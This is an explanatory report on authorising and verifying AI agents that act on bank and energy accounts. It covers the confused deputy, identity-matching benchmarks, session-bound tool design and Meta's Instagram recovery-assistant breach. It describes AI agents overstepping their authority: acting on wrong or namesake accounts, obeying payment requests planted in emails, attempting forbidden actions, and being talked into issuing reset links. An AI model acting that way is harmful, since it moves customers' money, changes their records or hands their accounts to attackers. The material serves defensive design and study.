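# Authorisation and delegation for AI agents acting on financial and utility accounts

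## What it means to tie an agent's authority to one account

Banks, energy suppliers and other companies that keep accounts for customers (providers) now deal with AI agents, programs that use a language model to decide on actions and then carry them out. An agent can read out a balance, enter a meter reading or send a payment. For each action, the provider has to be sure that it applies to the right account and that someone entitled to that account asked for it. The methods for checking this come partly from computer security, where engineers have worried since the 1970s about programs that act on someone else's authority, and partly from the law of accounts and payments.

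Some agents work for the provider. E.ON Next, a British energy supplier, runs a voice assistant that answers all of its residential calls. According to Lennertz in *Connecting the future*, it supports more than five million accounts, and its tasks include meter readings and payments. Another of the company's assistants verifies callers before a member of staff picks up. Octopus Energy (2026) tried an assistant for email, which over three months handled about 8,000 messages a week, or 4% of the company's UK customer email, including questions about payment dates and account details. Mutual Trust Bank in Bangladesh goes further and lets its telephone agent activate cards and generate PINs, The Daily Star reported.

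A customer's agent is chosen by the customer and acts on an account at a provider that may know nothing about it. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that major US banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts, usually because the customer had shared a username and password. Most banks' rules forbid this, and several banks have begun to block or restrict such agents. Other agents work by telephone. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) reports that Grok Bot calls businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers, who bear the legal responsibility for its calls. When it calls a supplier whose own line is automated, no person is on the call.

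### Authentication, authorisation, delegation and impersonation

Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request. A supplier's agent authenticates a caller when it texts a code to the phone number on file and asks her to read it back. Authorisation means deciding whether that person or program may take a particular action on a particular account. If the caller reads the code back correctly and then asks to change the tariff at her neighbour's house, the agent should still refuse, because confirming her identity doesn't give her authority over her neighbour's account.

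When a customer uses an agent to deal with a provider, the provider has more to authenticate. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) distinguishes between confirming the agent software's identity and confirming who the user is and which permissions that user meant to delegate. The provider uses both to decide whether the agent may take a particular action for that person at that time.

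The provider also needs to know whether the agent is acting under its own identity or the customer's. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for exchanging one digital credential for another, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity while representing someone else, so a bank's log would show a payment by a named budgeting agent on behalf of its customer. Under impersonation, the bank cannot tell the agent from the customer. For example, if a customer types her password into an agent and it logs in as her, the log shows only the customer.

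Jones and colleagues allow for an impersonating credential that covers only some rights, expires, or works only once. Banks are encountering shared passwords, which have none of these restrictions built in. Mills found that many banks could not tell whether an agent's activity followed the user's instructions, and one executive described difficulty distinguishing an agent the customer had authorised from one that had got in without permission.

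South wants delegation to replace impersonation, and *AI Identity* (2026) helps explain why it has not. OAuth 2.0, the common protocol that lets a person give one application access to an account held elsewhere, assumes that the person is present to consent and that authority travels a single step, from one application to one service. *AI Identity* argues that developers who apply it unchanged to agents end up either reusing the user's own access token (a short-lived digital credential that a program presents in place of a password) or issuing broad standing keys.

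### A grant of authority as six fields

Delegation makes the agent visible, but a visible agent can still have too much power. Binding limits that power by tying a grant of authority to a named person, agent, account, set of permitted actions, limit and period, so that nobody can use the grant for anything else. The grant can be pictured as a record with these six fields.

Published designs already contain much of this. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed credential that identifies the user and the agent and lists the agent's permissions and their restrictions. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, adds a rule that no agent may pass on more authority than it holds, and recommends a time limit. For a bank or an energy supplier, the account and the payment limit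 should have separate fields, because "may make payments" doesn't specify which account the agent may pay from or how much it may pay.

If the record names no person, the provider cannot check anyone's rights over the account. A provider's agent with a standing permission to change payment details will then change them for whoever contacts it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets the strict standard that cryptographic evidence should trace the authority at every step back to a human grant, however many programs the request has passed through.

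If the agent field is blank, anyone who holds the credential can use the grant. A thief can copy the credential from one program and use it from another, and the provider will accept it. The same gap lets an agent bring in other agents to help it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a worker agent that creates a delegate with access to more tools than the worker had.

When the account field is blank, the agent fills in the account number. It may mishear a digit, or copy the number from an old statement or from text that a fraudster planted. The result is a wrong-account write, which is a change to the wrong person's account. Checking the number's format does not help, because the wrong number is usually a valid account number.

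A credential can also unintentionally give an agent more access than its task needs. A token carries labels, called scopes, for the kinds of access it gives. Under the standard that Jones and colleagues wrote, a program that requests several scopes at several services is requesting every scope at every service. For example, an agent might need to read balances at a savings service and make payments at a current-account service. If it asks for both in one request, it asks for four rights instead of two, including the right to make payments from savings.

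*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which losing a limit on permitted actions leads to a payment that nobody wanted. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes that request to a second agent that handles finance, but without the read-only restriction. The finance agent holds a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The service at the end of the chain has no way to detect that the user had asked for a summary.

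Restrictions can also be lost when a system turns the user's approval into a credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send one document to one recipient, and the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks that permission correctly, so it would deliver anything to anyone. An approval to "pay this supplier" can become a general permission to "make payments" in the same way.

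A limit has to cover the whole task, not just each payment. A cap of £100 per payment would let an agent pay a £90 bill twice. Zhou and Zhang describe two ways this can happen without malice. An agent may split the work between two helpers, each with permission for one purchase, and both may buy. Or it may repeat a request after a timeout when the original had gone through. They conclude that the system must keep a shared count, and must check what remains and reserve it in a single step.

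The period matters most when the user changes their mind. *DelegateGuard* points out that a worker agent that still has a live token after the user cancels the task can keep using it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related failure in which a supervising agent stops but its helpers keep running. A check at the start of the task catches neither case, so withdrawing authority has to interrupt work in progress, but it cannot reverse a payment the agent has already submitted.

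### The confused deputy

Several of these failures are versions of one that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The computer-sharing company Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into runnable form, which kept statistics about its own use. To let it save those statistics, the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also contained the company's billing records.

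Users of the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the billing file. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with its output.

Hardy did not blame the code, which had been correct until the engineers added the permission. He thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, itself and its user, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. A program in that position is a confused deputy, meaning that someone who lacks authority over something can get the program to use its own authority on their behalf.

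Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred a capability, a single object that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler this object instead of typing a file name. Users had no capability for the billing file, so they could not have made the compiler write to it.

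A provider's agent with access to every customer record is in the compiler's position. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition formally. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. A confused deputy arises when an agent acts on a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In the paper's example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent may open the database, and it answers. The same mismatch arises when a caller with one account uses an agent that can open five million. The agent can open every account, but the caller is entitled to only one, and the only thing keeping the caller out of the rest is which account number the agent uses next.

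The problem is worse for agents built on language models than for Hardy's compiler, where the user had to type a file name into a command. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that a hostile request to an agent can be inside an email or a document, and that whether the agent obeys it is a matter of probability. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that developers do not generally train models to question the authority of whoever gives an instruction.

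*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) measured how often 27 models attempted a forbidden action when planted text presented it as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the sort a company might choose for high-volume work, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. The trials took place in a sandbox, so they measure how often models attempt the action, not how often real losses occur.

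Whether an attempt becomes a loss depends on the software around the model. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call with a particular account number is allowed. A developer who simply relies on those defaults has therefore built a confused deputy.

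People disagree about how far this can be fixed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy but not a language model, because a model has no internal boundary between instructions and data. The article's advice is to constrain the agent with ordinary, predictable software and, while it processes someone's text, to limit its privileges to that person's. On a supplier's phone line, the agent could then open only the caller's record during the call. That is close to Hardy's remedy, and it would deal with most of the five million. It works less well when the caller has legitimate access to more than one account.

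### Rosa, Tom and Ines

Suppose Rosa has an electricity account in her own name and a joint bank account with Tom. Her mother, Ines, has savings at the same bank and has granted Rosa a power of attorney, a legal document that lets one person act for another. Ines is the donor and Rosa is her attorney, though an attorney in this sense need not be a lawyer. Rosa's one bank login shows both the joint account and Ines's savings. She gives the login to an AI agent and asks it to "pay the electricity bill".

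Suppose the bill is £90, the joint account has £40 in it and the savings account has £6,000. An agent that looks for an account with enough money will choose the savings account. The login is genuine, Rosa has the power to move money out of that account, the supplier is real and the amount is correct. No attacker was involved, but the agent has still spent Ines's money on Rosa's bill.

Limiting the agent to Rosa's own privileges would not have prevented this, because those privileges cover the savings. The formal test for a confused deputy would also have missed it, because the test applies only when the user lacks access, and Rosa has it. But Hardy's diagnosis fits her well, because she holds authority from two sources, as an account holder and as her mother's attorney, and the login gives her no way to indicate which she is using. The person field therefore needs both her name and the capacity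 in which she acts.

| Field | What the bank login supplies | What this payment needs |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Rosa | Rosa as joint account holder, not as Ines's attorney |
| Agent | Nothing; the session looks like Rosa's | The agent she instructed |
| Account | The joint account and Ines's savings | The joint account |
| Permitted actions | Whatever Rosa can do online | A payment to her electricity supplier, for her account there |
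| Limit | The bank's general limits for Rosa | The amount of this bill, once |
| Period | Until Rosa changes the password or the bank blocks access | Until the agent pays the bill or Rosa cancels the request |

With this record in force, the agent would find £40 in the joint account and have to go back to Rosa.

Credentials, people and accounts don't match one to one elsewhere in the household either. One login opens two accounts. Tom and Rosa hold the first jointly, so the agent can read Tom's transactions although he never agreed to it, and the account's terms determine whether Rosa can authorise a payment alone. The second belongs to Ines, who took no part in the request. The electricity account is with a different company, where the bank login doesn't work. If the agent rings the supplier to query the £90 before paying, it needs a separate grant there with its own six fields, and the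 supplier's agent has to decide whether to believe it.

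## Checking who is asking and finding the right account

Before a provider's agent changes anything for a caller, it has to confirm the caller's identity and find the caller's record. If an impostor recites Rosa's details, the agent may find Rosa's record but wrongly accept the caller as Rosa. If the supplier has another customer with Rosa's name in the same postcode, Rosa can answer every question truthfully and the agent may still change the other customer's tariff. The two checks are easy to confuse because they use the same details. The agent has to open a record before it can check the caller's answers.

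### What matching details prove

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests customer-service agents in a simulated bank, with 97 tasks and about 700 documents on products and policies. The bank instructs the agent to verify customers before looking up or changing their information. The customer must correctly give any two of four details: date of birth, email address, phone number and postal address. A full name or user ID doesn't count. The agent must log the verification and must not reveal anything about the customer beforehand. One verification covers the whole conversation.

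In a sample conversation, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze two debit cards, and gives an email address, a date of birth and a phone number. The agent finds the record by the email address, logs the verification, and only then lists the accounts and freezes the cards. The email address also counts as a matching detail, although it will always match the record it was used to find. If the customer had given only the email address and the date of birth, the date of birth would have been the only detail that could fail to match.

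Two matching details show that the caller knows facts about the customer, but not that the caller is the customer. Rosa knows all four of her mother's details and could pass as Ines. Tom could pass as Rosa, as could an agent to which she had given her details or a stranger with a stolen customer file. The details rarely change, so anyone who learns them can use them for years. A code texted to the phone on file tests whether the caller has that phone now. Neither method shows that one person may act for another, so a caller like Rosa needs a way to say that she is ringing on her mother's behalf.

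The best model in the original tests completed about a quarter of these banking tasks, and the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* leaderboard has since reached 51.3%. Most failures are unrelated to identity, but in about 4% of those Shi and colleagues analysed, the agent accepted a customer's statement without checking it. In one task, the customer says the bank has approved all of his disputes, and many agents credit his account although the system still shows one under review.

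### Guessing across many accounts

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different rule for the billing line of a simulated electricity supplier. The caller gives an account number, a full name and one further detail: the last four digits of a payment card, the postcode or the amount of the last bill. Ordinary software compares these with the records. It gives the agent only the result of the match and the number of attempts left, and it locks after three failures.

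Suppose a thief has the names and account numbers of 100,000 customers and guesses the card digits. Assume that all 10,000 combinations are equally likely and that the thief makes three different guesses for each account. The chance of opening any one account is 3 in 10,000, which is low. Across the whole list, the thief can expect to open

100,000 × 3/10,000 = 30 accounts.

The lock protects each customer well, but the thief doesn't mind which accounts open and can use software to make the many calls needed. The provider therefore has to count failures across accounts as well as within them, for example by calling number and for the whole line. An attack on this scale produces nearly 300,000 failed attempts, which are easy to notice if the provider counts them this way. A longer code also helps. With a random six-digit code and the same three guesses, the expected number of opened accounts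 falls to 0.3.

The calculation assumes that the thief has to guess card digits, but the billing line's design lets the caller give a postcode instead. When callers can choose which detail to give, the check is only as strong as the easiest option, and a thief whose list includes addresses already has the postcode.

An agent can also help a thief by saying which detail was wrong after a failed check. Suppose the thief needs both a four-digit number and a date of birth, and that there are 20,000 possible dates. There are 200 million combinations, but if the agent says which detail was wrong, the thief can find each one separately, in at most 30,000 attempts in total. Meyer and colleagues' software keeps this information from the agent. Their instructions also forbid the agent to guess which detail failed or to suggest a corrected account number, because a language model can make up an answer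 that no tool gave it.

### When two customers match

A truthful caller can still match more than one record. Suppose a bank has a million customers and finds them by name and postcode, and assume that any two customers have a 1 in 100 million chance of sharing both. The chance is tiny, but a million customers form about 500 billion pairs:

(1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2) × 1/100,000,000 ≈ 5,000 pairs.

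If the 5,000 pairs don't overlap, about 10,000 people, or 1% of customers, share a name and postcode with someone else. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of customers, so a company with five million would have about 125,000. Common surnames raise the true figure, as do families in which a father and son have the same name and address. Also matching on date of birth lowers it sharply. If dates of birth are spread evenly over 20,000 days, the expected number of pairs that share all three details is 5,000/20,000, or 0.25.

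When two records look alike, an agent can make the right change to the wrong one. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing a colleague called Alex when there are several. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but those set up to act directly acted on the wrong person, document or account in 24% to 26% of runs. Software that blocked any action until the agent had settled on one record eliminated these errors, but the agents then completed fewer tasks because they stopped to ask.

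### When an agent may act on a record

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise test for when an agent must stop to ask. The agent may act only if it has dealt with every claim that the request states or, in an idea taken from linguistics, presupposes. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation fits that name, while "Delete the folder, it is empty" states outright that the folder is empty.

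Let σ be the set of situations that could have produced what the agent has seen so far, and let each claim φ be the set of situations in which it is true. An action is licensed if, for every claim φ behind it,

σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Q ∩ V, or φ ∈ D.

The condition σ ⊆ φ means the agent has seen enough to know the claim is true, for example because a search that lists every match returned one reservation. Q contains the claims the agent has put to the user as open questions. V contains the claims in Q that the user then decided in favour of the action, or answered by telling the agent to go ahead anyway. D contains the claims the agent has told the user about while the action can still be undone. The agent should settle a claim by looking where it can, and otherwise ask the user.

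For an account, the claim is usually that only one record fits the caller. Whether the agent can know this depends on what its lookup returns. Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 tasks like the flight cancellation, each with an irreversible action. They varied only the search results and recorded how often agents acted without asking. They tested 36 earlier agents from many vendors (35 in the warning-note condition) and the three newest Claude and GPT models available to them in October 2026.

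| Matching records and search result | 36 earlier agents, average | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record, returned | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Two records, only the first returned | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| Two records, the first returned with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| Two records, the first returned, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
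| Two records, the first returned with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two records, both returned | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The earlier agents usually stopped when they saw both reservations, but when they saw only one reservation and a count of two, most acted on the one they could see. They generally understood the count. Llama 4 Maverick gave the right number every time the user asked how many reservations there were, yet it cancelled a reservation in every run with the count and in 98% of runs with both listed. DeepSeek V3.2 acted in only 3% of runs with the count and in none with the list. Some agents avoided mistakes by asking about nearly everything. Gemini 3.8 Flash never acted when it saw a list or a count of two, but it acted in only 23% of runs when there was just one reservation.

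An agent can see from the count that it can open the other record. Earlier agents that opened it acted in 8% of runs, compared with 74% for those that didn't. The agents chose whether to open it, so part of the difference may be that cautious agents do so more often. But the same model can behave either way. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b opened the other record in 8% of runs and acted in 95%. At high effort, it opened the record in 95% and acted in 3%. The three newest models always opened it.

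A user's claims can make an agent more or less careful. When the user said that a record such as a folder was empty and a count showed one item, the rate of acting fell from 67% to 28% among the 27 agents that reliably acted on true claims. When the user said "there is only one" reservation and the count showed two, the rate rose from 65% to 78% among the 18 agents that reliably acted on a single match. GLM-4.7's rate rose from 9% to 95% because it almost stopped opening the other record. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents check claims about the record they are about to change but trust claims about other records. The newest models read both records and never acted. A caller can't know that nobody else has her name, and if she insists that nobody does, a weaker agent is more likely to make an error.

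Relying on agents to tell the user afterwards was a poor safeguard. When the researchers made the action reversible for 13 earlier agents, 12 acted even though the count showed another match. Eleven of those 12 mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

### What no agent can detect

The newest models were almost perfectly careful when something pointed to another record and not at all careful when nothing did. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Compare a world in which one record fits the description with a world in which two do. Suppose that anything the agent is allowed to read returns the same results, with the same probabilities, in both. Let α₁ be the probability that the agent acts before asking its first question when there is one record, and α₂ the probability when there are two. Then

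α₁ = α₂

for every agent, whatever its model or instructions.

The proof goes through the conversation one move at a time. The agent starts with the same information in both worlds, so each possible first move has the same probability in both. If it reads something, the possible results and their probabilities are also the same, so the same reasoning applies to its next move, and so on until it acts or asks. An agent that acts without asking on 90% of ordinary calls will therefore do so on 90% of calls where a second record exists. It can lower the second figure only by questioning ordinary callers more often too. If the two worlds look slightly different, α₁ and α₂ can differ by at most the total variation distance between the worlds, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of possible conversations.

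The same reasoning applies to any check that only reads the conversation, such as an extra instruction or a second model that reviews each action, because it can't supply information that the lookup leaves out. The experiments support this. One added instruction told agents to act only within what the user's words authorised, and to ask if a description fitted more than one record. When agents could see how many records matched, it cut the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. When the search returned only the first match, the instruction made 23 of the 36 agents much less willing to act when only one record matched. But no agent's rate of acting differed by more than 9 percentage points between one matching record and two.

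### Two customers in one shop

Zhao and colleagues then tested a lookup tool from tau-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks. The tool takes a name and zip code and returns the first customer who matches, even if others match too. The simulated shop has only 500 customers, and no two share both details, so the original tasks could not reveal this flaw.

The researchers added a namesake to 87 tasks, with the caller's name, town and zip code but a different street and different orders. Thirteen earlier agents each ran every task, with another model playing the caller. When the namesake came first in the shop's records, the agents changed the namesake's records or used the namesake's payment method in 23% of the 1,131 conversations, usually without questioning the account first. Individual agents made this error in between 13 (Qwen3.5-9B) and 24 (GLM-5) of their 87 conversations.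 Newer models did no better. Claude Opus 5.5 made it in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40. The error never occurred when the namesake came after the caller in the records.

The order of records is usually fixed, so the same person in each pair would have this problem on every call. At the bank with 5,000 colliding pairs, this would affect about 5,000 customers. If each called once a year to change something, and agents erred as often as in the simulation, they would change the wrong account about 1,150 times a year.

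The researchers then gave the simulated caller its own street address and compared several fixes. In the table, a disclosure means the agent told the caller something from the namesake's profile or orders, such as an email address or order number. The figures for returning every customer, with or without masking, are averages across both orderings of the records.

| Lookup | Wrong-account writes | Disclosures | Tasks completed |
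|---|---|---|---|
| No namesake in the records | none possible | none possible | 66.0% |
| Returns the first match, namesake first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Returns every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns every match with house numbers partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Asks for the street and returns only the customer who matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Returning every match prevented most writes to the wrong account, but agents usually read both profiles to tell the customers apart and then repeated some of what they had read. Hiding part of the house number reduced this, but it also led many agents to read out the remaining choices, and they named the namesake's street in 64% of the conversations where this could be measured. The street check avoided both problems. When two customers match, it returns an error that requests the street address and shows neither record. The agent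 asks the caller, passes on the answer and receives one account. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 35 of 40 tasks this way, compared with 36 when there was no namesake.

The zeros follow from the design if the caller knows the street and tells the truth. Zhao and colleagues did not test a caller who lies, and they point out that the lookup works for anyone who knows the address, so a provider still has to authenticate the caller. The street check both specifies the detail that separates the customers and hides the records until the caller gives it, and the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

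Asking the caller a question did not reliably prevent writes to the wrong account. In the runs where the caller didn't know which details would help and the lookup returned every match, agents made 86 such writes. In 67 of these cases, the agent had already raised a doubt about the account, and in 64 of those the caller had answered. The simulated caller had no email address to give and often picked one that the agent had just read out.

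Few real tools are as bad as the one in tau-bench. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools and found only four that clearly return just the first of several matches. But among non-benchmark tools that cap their results, about two in five gave no indication that more existed, in most cases because the tool discarded that information after the underlying service had supplied it. Nearly all of these tools return at least ten records, so two people with the same name would both appear, but a search on a common surname could still leave someone out.

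### Missing a mismatch in plain view

Even when a lookup returns the evidence an agent needs, the agent may overlook it. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 93 tasks in a simulated shop. The caller gives a real customer's email address with the wrong name, so the profile the agent finds by email shows a different name. The agent's instructions require the email address, name and zip code to match before it discloses or changes anything. To succeed, it must explicitly notice the conflict and avoid exposing or altering the customer's data.

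Nine models each tried every task once, and human reviewers checked the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded most often (73%), followed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash (65%), GLM-5.2 (62%), GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash (51% each), GLM-4.5-Air (46%), MiniMax-M3 (38%), Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (19%) and gpt-oss-120b (12%). An agent had to point out the conflict to succeed, so some failures may have involved no disclosure.

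Agents missed the mismatch about as often with one simple delivery query as with three returns and exchanges, so harder tasks were not the cause. It also made no difference whether the false name resembled the email address or was unrelated to it. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the agents were not reliably comparing the fields, and recommend that ordinary software check identity and permission before the agent receives any data.

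None of the three newest models from Zhao and colleagues' study were included. They might do better, since they detected every visible second record in that study. But a provider can compare two names with code instead of a language model. Code can do this every time, and it keeps working if the provider later switches to a cheaper model.

### Choosing details and designing lookups

These results suggest a procedure for a provider that is setting up a line or reviewing one.

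1. For each detail, list who else could know it. Relatives know birthdays and addresses, and a stolen bill shows an account number and the amount owed. Before an agent moves money or changes contact details, require something that these people don't have, such as a code sent to the phone on file.
2. Work out how many accounts a thief could expect to open by guessing across the whole customer list, using the easiest detail that the line accepts. Limit failures for each account, for each calling number and for the line as a whole.
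3. Count the customers who share the fields that the lookup uses. This is a simple query on the provider's own records, and it is better than an estimate. If any do, add a field that separates them.
4. Have the lookup compare the details itself. It should return one account when exactly one matches, and otherwise name the further detail it needs without showing any candidates. The provider's other tools should stay blocked until this succeeds.
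5. Tell the agent to ask open questions, such as "What is your street address?" It should never offer a choice of addresses or say which detail was wrong.
6. Don't count a detail twice. If the street address picked out the record from two namesakes, the caller should give other details to prove her identity.
7. Where staff or agents need a search that can return several records, make it state when it has left some out.

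Each of these measures will stop some honest callers. On the telephone, the agent has to hear the details correctly before it can compare them. *EVA-Bench* (2026) tested twelve voice systems and found that between 60% and 93% of callers got through authentication in conversations without added difficulties, depending on the system. Background noise and unfamiliar accents make authentication harder. *τ-Voice* (2026) warns that voice agents may systematically underserve people with non-standard accents or speech impediments.

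Looser matching helps these callers but weakens the check. The software that Meyer and colleagues used accepts names that sound alike, and 1,027 of their 4,200 calls passed only because of this. It still rejected "Kamila" when the record said "Camila", because it requires the first letters to match. Accepting similar names also increases the number of customers who match one another, so the provider should run the count in step 3 with the line's matching rule.

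The provider faces a similar choice over how many attempts to allow. Suppose the agent mishears an honest caller on one attempt in five, independently each time. Then 0.8% of honest callers would be locked out with three attempts, and 4% with two. The thief with 100,000 accounts would open 30 with three attempts and 20 with two, so allowing only two would prevent ten break-ins but lock out five times as many honest callers. An agent that mishears an accent once will probably mishear it again, so both lockout rates would be higher for callers with that accent.

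It is often better to keep three attempts and change how callers give the details. A caller can type digits on the keypad or spell a name, and the agent can read back what it heard as long as it doesn't reveal what is on file. Someone who has moved house may not remember which address the supplier holds, so the line needs to accept another detail. Callers who still fail should be able to reach a member of staff, who needs to apply the same standard because a fraudster who fails with the agent can also ask for a person.

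## Enforcing the match in software and testing it

A provider can put a rule such as "verify the caller before opening an account" in the prompt, the standing instructions a language model reads before each conversation, or in the code of the tools, the programs through which an agent looks up or changes a record. A model usually follows its prompt, but it also receives the caller's words and any document it opens as text, and any of that text can change what it does next. If the tool's code requires verification, the tool won't run until the caller has passed it, whatever the caller has said to the model.

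*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) put the rule in the prompt and tested eleven voice agents on a simulated bank's card line, over 3,300 calls. The agent had to find the account from the last four digits of a card, then ask for the caller's name and either the address or the phone number on file. It could see the record while it compared the answers, but the prompt forbade it to read anything back until they matched. The agents were good at refusing to act for callers who failed, but they would then tell the caller which detail was wrong, which would help a thief who was guessing.

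The same group's later benchmark, VAmoS Energy, is the simulated electricity billing line described earlier. Meyer and colleagues put the rule in its code, so the account tools won't run until the caller has passed verification, and the code never shows the agent which detail failed.

### Who supplies the account number

Suppose Rosa rings her electricity supplier, passes verification and asks for a fixed tariff. In the simplest design, the model supplies the account number:

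```
change_tariff(account_number, new_tariff):
    record = find_account(account_number)
    record.tariff = new_tariff
    save(record)
```

The model writes a call such as `change_tariff("40718263", "fixed")` and the software runs it. If the model writes 40718268 instead, the software changes another customer's tariff, because nothing in the call connects the account number to the caller who passed verification. The prompt can tell the model to use only the verified account, and it usually will, but the tool runs either way, which makes this another case of the confused deputy problem.

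The alternative is to take the account from the session, a record that the provider's server keeps for one call or login:

```
verify_caller(session, details):
    session.account = none
    matches = find_matching_accounts(details)
    if there is exactly one match:
        session.account = that account
        return "verified"
    return "not verified"

change_tariff(session, new_tariff):
    if session.account is none:
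        return "refused"
    record = find_account(session.account)
    record.tariff = new_tariff
    save(record)
```

In VAmoS Energy, the server attaches the session to each call, and the model fills in only the tariff. The call has no field for an account number, so a misheard digit or a planted instruction cannot change a neighbour's tariff. A working version would also count failed attempts and, when two records match, ask for a detail that distinguishes them.

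The design depends on correct verification and on every tool following the pattern. If `verify_caller` picks a namesake's record, every later tool will use that record. A general search tool that accepts any account number, perhaps one the provider first built for its staff, would again let the agent reach accounts other than the caller's.

When a caller has more than one account, the session should hold one account at a time, along with the capacity in which the caller is acting. If Rosa wants to switch from the joint account to her mother's savings, the software can build a list of accounts from the bank's records of her rights and offer it to the agent. The agent could still pick the wrong account from the list, but it could not reach any others.

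Even when software fixes which account the model acts on, the model still fills in every other value. It can email a customer's statement to the wrong address, or pay the wrong supplier from the correct account. Each of these values therefore needs its own check, and values that control access to the account need the strictest one.

### The Instagram account-recovery failure

In spring 2026, a missing check of this kind let strangers take over Instagram accounts. Meta, Instagram's owner, had an AI support assistant for locked-out users that could act on recovery details, including the email address that receives a password-reset link. The software did not check that the address supplied was the one on file. Banks and energy suppliers also use an email address or phone number to let customers back in, so the same omission would be at least as serious there.

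The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, and list 20,225 people affected. That total is best read as an upper bound. In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, the company called its count of 37 users in that state an upper bound because the account owners may have made some of the logins themselves. The letter's count covers people who had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, reported from internal documents that about 34,000 accounts were affected, of which the attackers breached 20,000.

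Meta switched off the assistant on the day it discovered the problem and cancelled the reset links that the faulty path had generated. It made the owners of potentially affected accounts authenticate again and told them to reset their passwords. It promised to repair the check before bringing the tool back and to review similar recovery systems across its platforms. According to Isaac and Tan, it left its other AI support products running and paused one experiment.

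### Model, code or decision

Meta wrote in its letter that the assistant had "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, blamed the model. He expected Meta to block this tactic but thought many others would remain, and concluded that chatbots are "not trustworthy enough for this application". Willison (2026) objected to connecting a support bot to a process that could hand over an account in one step.

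Comparing the two email addresses in code would have blocked the request even if the model had been persuaded. A more suspicious model would have refused only some of the attackers, because their requests can look the same as those from honest users who have lost their old email account and need to give a new address. Taking the power away from the assistant would also have stopped the attacks, but it would have hindered legitimate account recovery. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its support agents had raised the number of US and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in a year.

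The missing comparison was therefore the most direct cause, and changing the model was the least useful remedy. But Meta's defence of the assistant also supports Willison. If the tool worked as intended, Meta intended a design in which one missing comparison was enough to lose an account. Schneier's argument matters most for the next tool a provider builds. Nobody can list all the ways to talk a model into making a request, so the designer should assume that the model will eventually make every call its tools allow, and consider what each call could do.

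Software that accepts only the address on file shuts out honest customers who can no longer read mail sent there. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* suggests sending a confirmation to the original address or a notification to a device the customer has already verified. Someone who has neither will need a slower route, such as a staff review and a waiting period during which the provider sends alerts to every contact detail it already holds.

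### Respecting the gate without doing the job

VAmoS Energy shows how much can go wrong after a provider has secured access. Meyer and colleagues ran 14 voice systems three times on each of 100 tasks, for 4,200 calls in September 2026. Every system had the same prompt and the same 16 tools. Each caller made two to four requests. One caller asks whether paperless billing is on and then wants to turn it on. The agent must read the email address aloud and wait for a reply before it makes the change.

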